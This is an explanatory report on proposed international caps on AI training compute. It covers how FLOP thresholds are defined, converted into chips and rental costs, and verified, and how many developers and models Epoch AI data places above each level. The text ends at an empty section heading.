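# How many developers, states and facilities an AI training-compute cap would bind

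## What a training cap limits and what has to be counted

A training-compute cap is a ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Since 2023 several researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements around such a ban, borrowing from arms-control treaties that limit the yield of a nuclear test or the tonnage of a warship. Their proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The choice of limit largely determines who would have to stop what they are doing, how many data centres inspectors would have to watch, and which governments would need to sign. Estimating whom a cap would bind does not show where the limit should be set on grounds of danger.

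### Training runs, FLOP and FLOP/s

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which turn an input such as a sentence into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The output depends on the network's parameters (also called weights), which are adjustable numbers. A model can have trillions of them, and they start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers feed in an example, compare the network's output with the right answer, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats these steps until the developer stops it, which for a large language model means processing trillions of words. Developers usually begin with *pre-training* on a huge general dataset. They follow it with *post-training*, further runs that turn the raw model into a useful assistant or improve it at tasks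 such as programming. Using the finished model is called *inference* and doesn't change the parameters.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step of the kind these computers perform, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^24 is a one with 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. FLOP/s looks almost the same on the page but means operations per second, the speed of a chip or of a cluster (a set of chips networked to work together). The two relate as distance relates to speed:

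total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the manufacturer's rated speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Because chips come in many makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put one H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cap on FLOP applies whether a run uses a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time. On the paper's assumptions, sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 50,000 would take under six hours.

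### Why the drafts limit FLOP

The fullest public defence of the choice to limit training compute is *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, where Scher and colleagues work, would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then a ban may come too late.

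By contrast, a developer can work out a training run's FLOP in advance. For the standard kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer would know before training that a cap of 10^24 FLOP forbids the run.

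Outsiders can also check the figure. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most FLOP they could have delivered. The inspector has to find the chips first, but chips are easier to find than software. Anthony Aguirre makes this argument in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He notes that code crosses borders easily, whereas one firm (ASML) makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips and one firm (TSMC) manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

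FLOP is still not a good measure of danger. MIRI concedes that it tracks capability only roughly, that the effects of post-training and heavy inference compute are poorly understood, and that the accounting rules are still ambiguous in places. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that even a cap set below common practice would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that remain legal.

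### Three instruments that people confuse

Scher and colleagues' draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, is useful for learning the vocabulary because it contains three different thresholds.

The training cap, called the Strict Threshold, is 10^24 FLOP. No training run may exceed it, though the treaty body could grant exceptions for things like safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Post-training has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, chiefly to stop people from substantially upgrading existing models.

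Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP, the monitored run threshold, without asking permission. For a run between that threshold and the cap, a developer must first declare it, hand over the code and an estimate of the total compute, give inspectors access to the data, and wait for approval.

The cluster registration threshold applies to hardware and is set as a number of chips. Any group of chips above 16 H100e must be in a declared facility, whatever the chips are used for. A hospital group that runs 24 H100s for medical imaging would have to register them, even if it had never considered training a language model.

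Much confusion comes from quoting one of these as if it were another. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which the forum post *Beyond the threshold* cites as an example of a measurable limit. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk and its provider takes on extra duties, but the Act does not forbid models because of their size. Another forum post, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, summarises a 2025 treaty proposal in which crossing the compute threshold likewise brings rigorous oversight and audits. Some plans from 2026 limit a different quantity. According to ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, they often ask companies to use less than 20% of their computing power for research. That kind of limit binds a company based on its total computing power, however small its individual training runs are.

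### Three things to count

The parties a training cap affects can be counted in at least three ways, because the developer that trains a model, the owner of the chips and the user that runs work on them need not be the same firm. Users often rent the chips from their owners.

A *currently bound actor* is a developer that already trains above the cap and would have to stop. A *capable actor* is a firm or state that could train above the cap with chips it owns or can rent, whether or not it has done so. Counting capable actors requires a time limit, since even a small cluster will exceed any compute total if it runs long enough. The third count covers facilities, meaning the sites (physical locations holding one or more clusters) that inspectors would need to watch.

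In a hypothetical country under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, company A has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on chips rented from company B, which keeps them in two data centres and has never trained anything large. Company C, a bank, owns enough chips to pass 10^24 FLOP in three months but uses them to detect fraud. Five universities own 24 H100s each, which would take about sixteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

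The cap binds one developer today, company A. If each run is limited to one year, three companies could break the cap, A by renting chips and B and C by using their own. If the treaty also requires registration at 16 H100e, inspectors would have eight sites on their list, three commercial clusters and five university clusters.

The figures also do not all change together. If the cap is raised to 10^26, nobody in the country has to stop anything, but B may well still be capable of exceeding it. The list of sites stays at eight unless the negotiators also raise the registration threshold. If A has its headquarters abroad, the government that can order it to stop may not be the one whose territory holds the chips.

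### The levels in published proposals

Numerical caps entered the treaty literature in 2023. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against extinction risk from AI, asked the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national caps at once and then write caps into a treaty. It argued that this was feasible partly because only "a few major data centers" were then powerful enough for advanced AI development. It gives no number of chips for this claim, which could hold only for a cap near the frontier, meaning the largest training runs at a given date.

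*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provides a treaty text with figures. Three proposals now give explicit levels for a ban.

| Proposal | Ban starts at | Oversight starts at | Cluster declaration starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, no number |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | above 16 H100e |
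| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP, and 10^20 FLOP/s for a model in operation | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | no number |

All three let the parties change the numbers later. Miotti expects his numbers to come down as algorithms improve, and has the parties review the cap at least once a year. Finke works with the same type of cap but doesn't specify a level, and considers how signatories might raise it in steps.

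The headline numbers are not fully comparable because the proposals prohibit different things. Miotti would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24. Under that wording, someone who downloads an existing model above the threshold is in breach even if they have never trained anything. Scher and colleagues would ban training but let people keep using existing models, because many developers have already released theirs for anyone to copy. The definition of a currently bound actor follows this narrower scope. Under Miotti's wording, the number of people bound at 10^24 would be far larger and probably impossible to establish.

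Aguirre's cap also differs in covering all the computation that goes into a model's output, including inference. The appendices to Keep the Future Human count data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the main run. If a developer uses one AI model to write training data for another, the computation behind that data counts too. A model whose pre-training alone used 8 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore exceed his 10^27 FLOP cap.

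Whether a cap binds a developer can also depend on the number format used in training. Chips can calculate with 32, 16 or 8 binary digits per number, and calculations with shorter numbers are faster. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the others. If regulators converted by length, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations would count as 2.5 × 10^23, well under his cap. Scher and colleagues' draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so the same run would count in full.

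### Where the frontier stands

Both caps of 10^24 FLOP are below the training compute that leading developers already use. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describe such models as near but not at the 2025 frontier. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 in mid-2025. The number of developers must be smaller, since one company often has several such models. Scher and colleagues defend a cap below current practice by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

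Aguirre wrote in 2025 that no AI system had yet used 10^27 FLOP, so a cap at his level would have bound no one at the time. I would not assume that is still true at the end of 2026. Scher and colleagues mention data centres with more than 100,000 H100e, and on their assumptions about speed and utilisation, a site of that size would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Few developers publish their compute totals, so most figures for the largest models are outside estimates with wide margins of error.

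### Whether any government has proposed a cap

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any government has agreed to or formally proposed a training-compute cap. The closest thing in the United States is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban is based on what a system can do, such as exceeding human cognitive ability, and press accounts of the bill mention no FLOP figure. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

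The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in the same month covers internal controls and audits. A former negotiator for the US committee on foreign investment, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, found nothing in the accord that legally compels the signatories to do anything. Industry proposals also leave out a training cap. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation with mandatory risk assessments and a 60-to-90-day wait before powerful new models could help build their successors. The summary of his proposal in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists no limit on the size of a training run.

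The Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin treats an AI treaty with China as something Washington might one day want to pursue.

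## Turning a cap into chips, days and money

To work out who could break a cap, a treaty drafter has to convert FLOP into a number of chips running for a certain time. That means rearranging the formula for the size of a run:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (rated speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If a run achieves half of that, each chip delivers about 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 130 H100s.

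The cost of a training run depends on how many chip-hours it uses. An H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 278,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. The price of an H100-hour depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

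| Cap | H100s needed for 90 days | H100-hours | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 13 | 27,800 | $76,000 | $98,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 278,000 | $760,000 | $980,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 2.78 million | $7.6 million | $9.8 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 27.8 million | $76 million | $98 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 278 million | $760 million | $980 million |

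MIRI estimates that a run at its 10^24 cap would cost around a million dollars, which fits the advertised rental rate. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so buying 130 would cost roughly $4 million, over five times as much as renting them for 90 days.

These sums cover the computing for one successful run. They leave out staff and earlier experiments, which can also use a lot of chips.

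Rents also vary between sellers and over time. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 an hour for reserved, prepaid H100s on Amazon's cloud service. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would have raised the cost of a 10^25 run from $4.7 million to $6.5 million. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* gives a provider's asking price of about 14.58 yuan an hour, or roughly $2, on a five-year lease.

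The cost estimates for 10^26 and 10^27 are the least realistic. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, so a customer who wanted 129,000 H100s for three months could not expect to get them at the going rate.

Newer chips reduce the number of chips a run needs more than they reduce its cost. Epoch AI rates one GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 2.53 H100e, so the 10^25 run needs about 510 of them and about 1.1 million chip-hours. Digital Citizen puts 2026 rents for the B200, another Blackwell chip, at roughly $5.50 to $5.80 an hour. At that rate the run costs $6.0 to $6.4 million, about a fifth less than on H100s at the index price. Amazon's Trainium2 raises the chip count instead. It is rated at 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, so the same run would take about 1,960 of them.

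### How far the assumptions move the answer

The conversion assumes 90 days, 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. Here is what happens to a run of 10^25 FLOP when those change, with rent at $2.74 an hour throughout:

| Assumptions | H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 50% utilisation, 8-bit | 1,290 | $7.6 million |
| 30 days | 3,870 | $7.6 million |
| 180 days | 645 | $7.6 million |
| 30% utilisation | 2,150 | $12.7 million |
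| 16-bit arithmetic | 2,580 | $15 million |
| 16-bit and 30% utilisation | 4,300 | $25 million |
| 16-bit, 30% utilisation and 30 days | 12,900 | $25 million |

Duration affects the number of chips most. Extending a run from 30 days to 180 cuts the count by a factor of six, while the changes in number format and utilisation alter it by factors of 2 and 1.7. Duration is also the least constrained assumption, because a FLOP cap doesn't limit how long a run may last. The practical limit is how long the developer is willing to wait, since a model that takes two years to train may be out of date when it is finished. MIRI calls the 730 days that sixteen H100s would need for 10^24 FLOP "unprecedentedly long".

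Using fewer chips for proportionally longer doesn't change the rent, because 100 chips for 60 days cost the same as 200 chips for 30. The rent does depend on how much work each chip does per hour, which depends on utilisation and number format.

If all three assumptions are unfavourable, the 10^25 run needs 12,900 H100s, the same number the first table gives for 10^26. An estimate of who could exceed a cap can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even if each assumption is plausible.

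Number format affects a chip's speed and can also affect what the regulator counts. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Engineers compare chips across formats using Total Processing Performance, which Epoch AI defines as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. For the H100 this is about 15,800 in either format, so the format makes little difference to conversions into H100e. It does affect FLOP totals, because an hour on the same chip can yield twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

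A treaty can also define its cap in a different number format from the one the developer uses. Miotti's definition uses 32-bit operations. If operations are converted by bit length, an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one, so a developer working in 8-bit could run about 520 H100s for 90 days before reaching 10^24 operations, instead of 130.

A treaty that counts only floating-point operations would leave another gap, since chips can also calculate with whole numbers. The reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI covered "integer or floating-point operations". Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends writing only "operations", in case training methods change.

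### Checking the conversion against real runs

DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same rated speed but slower links between chips. Training took about 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the formula gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues put V3 at 3 × 10^24, less than a third of that. The rule of thumb for language models (6 × parameters × tokens) gives a similar figure, 3.3 × 10^24, because V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

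So the formula overshot by a factor of three. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, which is 15% of their 8-bit rating and 30% of their 16-bit rating. Llama 3.1 405B, a run more than ten times larger, had similar utilization. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about 30.8 million H100-hours, which works out to 17% of the 8-bit rating.

Half the 8-bit rating equals the full 16-bit rating, so a developer training in 16-bit could match it only if the chips never paused. Some of the shortfall is time spent waiting or recovering from faults, and some is real work that the rule of thumb leaves out, such as calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

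A better estimate for a typical developer is about three times the chips and rents in the first table. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes roughly 400 H100s for 90 days and costs a little over $2 million, and a run of 10^27 takes about 400,000 H100s and costs over $2 billion. The original figures show what a very efficient developer might manage, so a drafter who wants to rule out violations would reasonably plan around them. MIRI's figures of a million dollars and 730 days also belong with the efficient case, since Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in 8-bit for their costs and about the same speed for their durations.

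### What counts towards a run

The DeepSeek check also shows why a treaty would have to specify which compute estimate decides compliance, and what happens when two estimates disagree. Under a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed 50% utilisation, would conclude that V3's training run had exceeded the limit. DeepSeek could calculate the total from the model's design and show that the run was well under it. Heim notes that no standard method exists and recommends calculating from the design.

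A cap would also have to define which computation counts toward the run. Heim would count only pre-training, because companies let customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and he thinks recalculating the total each time would be impractical. He would set a lower threshold to allow for later improvements, and estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

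Heim was writing about thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny, as in the EU and the 2023 US order. Leaving some computation out of the count does little harm there, because regulators can examine the model anyway. But under a ban that counts only pre-training, a developer can pre-train to just under the cap and then use several times as much compute on post-training without breaking any rule. The EU's AI Act uses broader wording, the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", but how much that includes is open to dispute.

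Reinforcement learning makes this harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, for example by checking whether its answer to a maths problem is correct. The model must first produce the answers, which is inference, so a regulator who counted only the computation that adjusts the parameters could miss much of the compute the developer used.

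Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The articles apply a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP to any training after pre-training, but the commentary explains that this cap is meant for models created before the agreement. A company that pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trained it with 2 × 10^23 would break the rule as written, even though its total is below 10^24.

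Producing synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, takes compute that is easy to overlook. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured it for two small models. Training and running the generator took 26.7% of all H100-hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. Counting those hours would raise the total by 36% and 24% over pre-training alone. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so their shares may differ, and developers can choose to generate more synthetic data.

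Aguirre's cap includes the computation used to generate training text, but Scher and colleagues' definition seems to exclude it, because generating text doesn't adjust any parameters. Counting the generator's own training as well would not be sensible, because any small model that learned from the output of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before its own training began.

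Developers also train models they never release, some to test settings and others in runs that go wrong. Scher and colleagues count large searches for good settings as training runs, so each trial must stay within the limits. This leaves open whether the trials' compute also counts toward the total for the model the developer keeps.

A hypothetical company under a cap of 10^24 FLOP uses 7 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^23 for post-training, 1.5 × 10^23 for generating synthetic data, and 4 × 10^23 for discarded trial runs.

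| What the regulator counts | Total | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^23 | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| The above and synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^24 | Yes |
| The above and discarded runs | 1.45 × 10^24 | Yes |

These rules make no difference to developers already far above a cap. DeepSeek-V3, for example, exceeds 10^24 on its pre-training alone. The rules decide whether a cap binds developers who are close to it, which at present is more likely with a cap of 10^26 or 10^27. Heim argues that small measurement errors aren't critical because training runs grow by an order of magnitude at a time. That would probably stop being true after a ban took effect, since developers who wanted the best legal model would all aim just below the cap.

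A treaty also needs a rule for split training runs. Without one, a developer could rent from several cloud companies so that none sees a total above the limit. Heim answers that a next-generation model needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and get the chips to work together.

How reassuring that is depends on the cap. To hide a 10^27 run from providers that each check for 10^26, a developer would need more than ten companies, each able to supply nearly 12,900 H100s for 90 days. With a 10^25 run and a 10^24 cap, each company would supply fewer than 130 H100s. EconoTimes collected advertised prices from 34 providers in a single week.

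## Counting the developers that have already trained above each level

Counting the developers a cap would stop requires outside estimates of training compute. The main public source is Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,500 models from 1950 to today. Epoch AI calls it the largest of its kind. Epoch AI labels models above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale" and has compiled a separate list of those above 10^25.

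### How Epoch AI finds large models

To make the 10^25 list, Epoch AI began with companies it knew had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It reviewed all their recent releases, then looked more briefly at other developers and at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Epoch AI also looked for developers it might have missed by checking benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Any language model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have used over 10^25 FLOP became a candidate. On two Chinese leaderboards, Epoch AI examined every model that outscored models known to have used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. It found no audio, biology or game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP.

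Epoch AI runs an automated Google search each week to find new models for its wider database, and staff add others by hand. It aims to add major models within two weeks of release but adds others only during periodic literature reviews.

These counts depend on developers announcing or releasing their models. A bank's or an intelligence agency's in-house model would not appear on a leaderboard. A company might also use 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model. That run would break a cap, but a search based on high scores would miss it.

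### Three ways to estimate a model's compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the institute estimates training compute when the developer doesn't disclose it. The first method uses the chips and the training duration, reversing the conversion from FLOP to chips. OpenAI disclosed that it trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older Nvidia chip rated at 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit training and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It considers 30 to 50% utilisation typical for large runs.

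The second method counts operations from the model's design and training data. Epoch AI prefers it because it needs no guess about utilisation. Its worked example is the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Processing one token took about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP, and training triples that because working out the corrections takes twice as many operations as producing the output. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total was about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/14,000 of the 10^23 line.

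Both methods fail when a company discloses neither its chips nor its model's size, which is now normal at the top of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes. For these models Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
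2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve relating compute to score.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median across all the benchmarks.

Algorithms improve over time, so newer models get better scores from the same compute. To allow for this, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

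It then tested the method on models whose compute was known, treating those figures as unknown. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out of the fit | Actual FLOP | Estimate from benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
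| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the benchmark method puts it above that threshold. The same error occurred with a mid-sized Llama 3 model in another test, where Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family. Across all of Epoch AI's tests, the method misplaced two of the five models that were below the threshold. A list built this way probably includes some models that used less than 10^25 FLOP.

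Epoch AI doesn't use benchmarks to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because these models use extra computation when answering, which raises their scores without any extra training. It includes o1 because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of this size. It compares the quality of video models with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

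In other cases the evidence is an executive's remark. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI derives from this a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead lists it at 1.0 × 10^25, the reported compute of Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better and Epoch AI assumes it used at least as much compute.

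### Thirty-three models from twelve developers

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Grouping them by developer gives twelve firms in four countries.

| Developer | Home country | Models | Largest estimate, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
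| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

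The table assigns Google DeepMind to the United States because its parent company is American. DeepMind's head office is in London, so a treaty that assigned developers by laboratory location would add a fifth country.

Eight of the 33 models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI labels those eight and two Anthropic models speculative. Removing all ten would leave 23 models but the same twelve developers, since each developer has at least one model with firmer evidence.

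The number of developers is more sensitive to errors in estimates near the cap. Twelve of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are at 2.2 × 10^25 or below, close enough to the cap to be within the benchmark method's average error. If a developer counted only when its largest estimate was more than 2.2 times the cap, Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei, Mistral and Aramco would drop out, leaving seven developers, all in the United States or China. France and Saudi Arabia are on the list because of three models with low-precision estimates between 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25.

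That test is too strict for some of the five, because Inflection reported the Inflection-2 figure itself and Epoch AI has good data for the Nvidia and Huawei models. But it shows that a drafter should be much more confident about OpenAI or Meta than about Aramco.

Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it can't rule out that they are above it. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55. They include two video models, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling, and counting Kling would add Kuaishou to the list of developers.

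The list is also more than a year old. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 24 models at the end of 2024, so the list grew by about nine in the following half-year. The paper's median forecast implies about 77 models by the end of 2026. Many of the new models will have come from developers already on the list, so the number of developers has probably grown more slowly than the number of models.

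The list of developers that have ever trained above the line also differs from the list of those a cap would stop. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, so a ban on future runs might not affect what remains of the company. But Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI listed it, and a cap that took effect then would have halted it.

### Moving the cap down to 10^24 and 10^23

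The table does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's best-known AI developers. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24, so a cap of 10^25 would have allowed both models. A cap of 10^24 would have blocked them, along with Yi-Lightning, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI trained with just under 10^25. Including these three companies, at least fifteen developers had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and there were certainly others.

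Scher and colleagues estimated 50 to 100 models above 10^24 at that time. The lower end is hard to believe because 33 models were above 10^25, which would leave only 17 between 10^24 and 10^25. If the 50 to 100 models averaged nearly three per developer, as the 33 do, they would come from about 18 to 36 developers.

Epoch AI has tracked the 10^23 level for longest, so it has been counted several times. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) confirmed 81 models from 18 countries above this level in April 2024. They found another 86 that might be above it but lacked confirmed training details. Epoch AI counted 221 models in October 2024 (*Large-Scale AI Models*) and at least 324 at the end of May 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

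The newest total comes from Epoch AI's chart of large models by country, which has data up to September 2025. The chart appears to stack the countries' totals so that its top line is the world total, about 453 models. That line also shows how many models in the later database had been released by each earlier date.

| Date | Count published at the time | Models released by then, in the later data |
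|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | about 204 |
| October 2024 | 221 | about 300 |
| May 2025 | at least 324 | about 420 |

Each count turned out to be too low. The 2024 search confirmed about 40% of the models Epoch AI later knew of, and the next two counts found about three quarters. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates, but much of it must be models Epoch AI found late. If the September 2025 count is also about three quarters complete, the real number at that date was around 600.

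The national shares are less clear than the total. If the chart is stacked, 169 of the 453 models came from China, 151 from the United States, 9 from the United Kingdom, 61 from other single countries and 63 from developers in more than one country. But in the text beside the chart, the United States has over half of the models, China has a quarter and the United Kingdom has 42. The text may be older than the data, or may count joint models differently.

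Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's data but counts a model once for every country where its authors' institutions are based, so adding up the national figures overstates the number of models. This method has some logic for a treaty, because a model built by an American and a British institution involves two governments.

### Why the count roughly triples with each tenfold cut

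There are 33 known models above 10^25 and 324 above 10^23, so the count rises a little over threefold with each tenfold drop in the level. At that rate, roughly 100 models would be above 10^24, which is the top of the range in Scher and colleagues' estimate.

The true increase is probably steeper, because Epoch AI misses more small models than large ones. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, and a company that spends that much usually wants customers to know about it. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at late-2026 rental prices, so a university group or a mid-sized firm can do one and publish nothing more than a technical paper.

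Epoch AI also classifies models as notable if they set a record on a benchmark, attracted over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost over $1 million, or were historically important. Only 156 of the 324 models qualified. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23 "could easily be 4x higher" than its projections, which cover only notable models.

Four versions of the 10^23 count give different rates of increase, all measured against the 33 models at 10^25:

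| Count at 10^23 | Models | Increase per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models only | 156 | 2.2 times |
| All models known in May 2025 | 324 | 3.1 times |
| Same date, with models found later | about 420 | 3.6 times |
| Four times the notable models | 624 | 4.3 times |

The first row understates the increase because the 33 models at 10^25 are not limited to notable ones, while the count they are compared with is. An increase of three to four times per step seems a reasonable working figure.

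Developers are harder to count than models at this level. If they averaged nearly three models each, as developers above 10^25 do, the 324 models would come from about 120 developers. The actual number could be lower because large companies release many small models, or higher because universities and start-ups often have just one. We can only say with any confidence that a cap of 10^23 would bind roughly ten times as many developers as a cap of 10^25, in at least 18 countries.

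The tripling doesn't continue at higher compute levels. Near the frontier the numbers fall much faster, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs and each new generation of models starts with only a few runs.

### What is publicly known at 10^26 and 10^27

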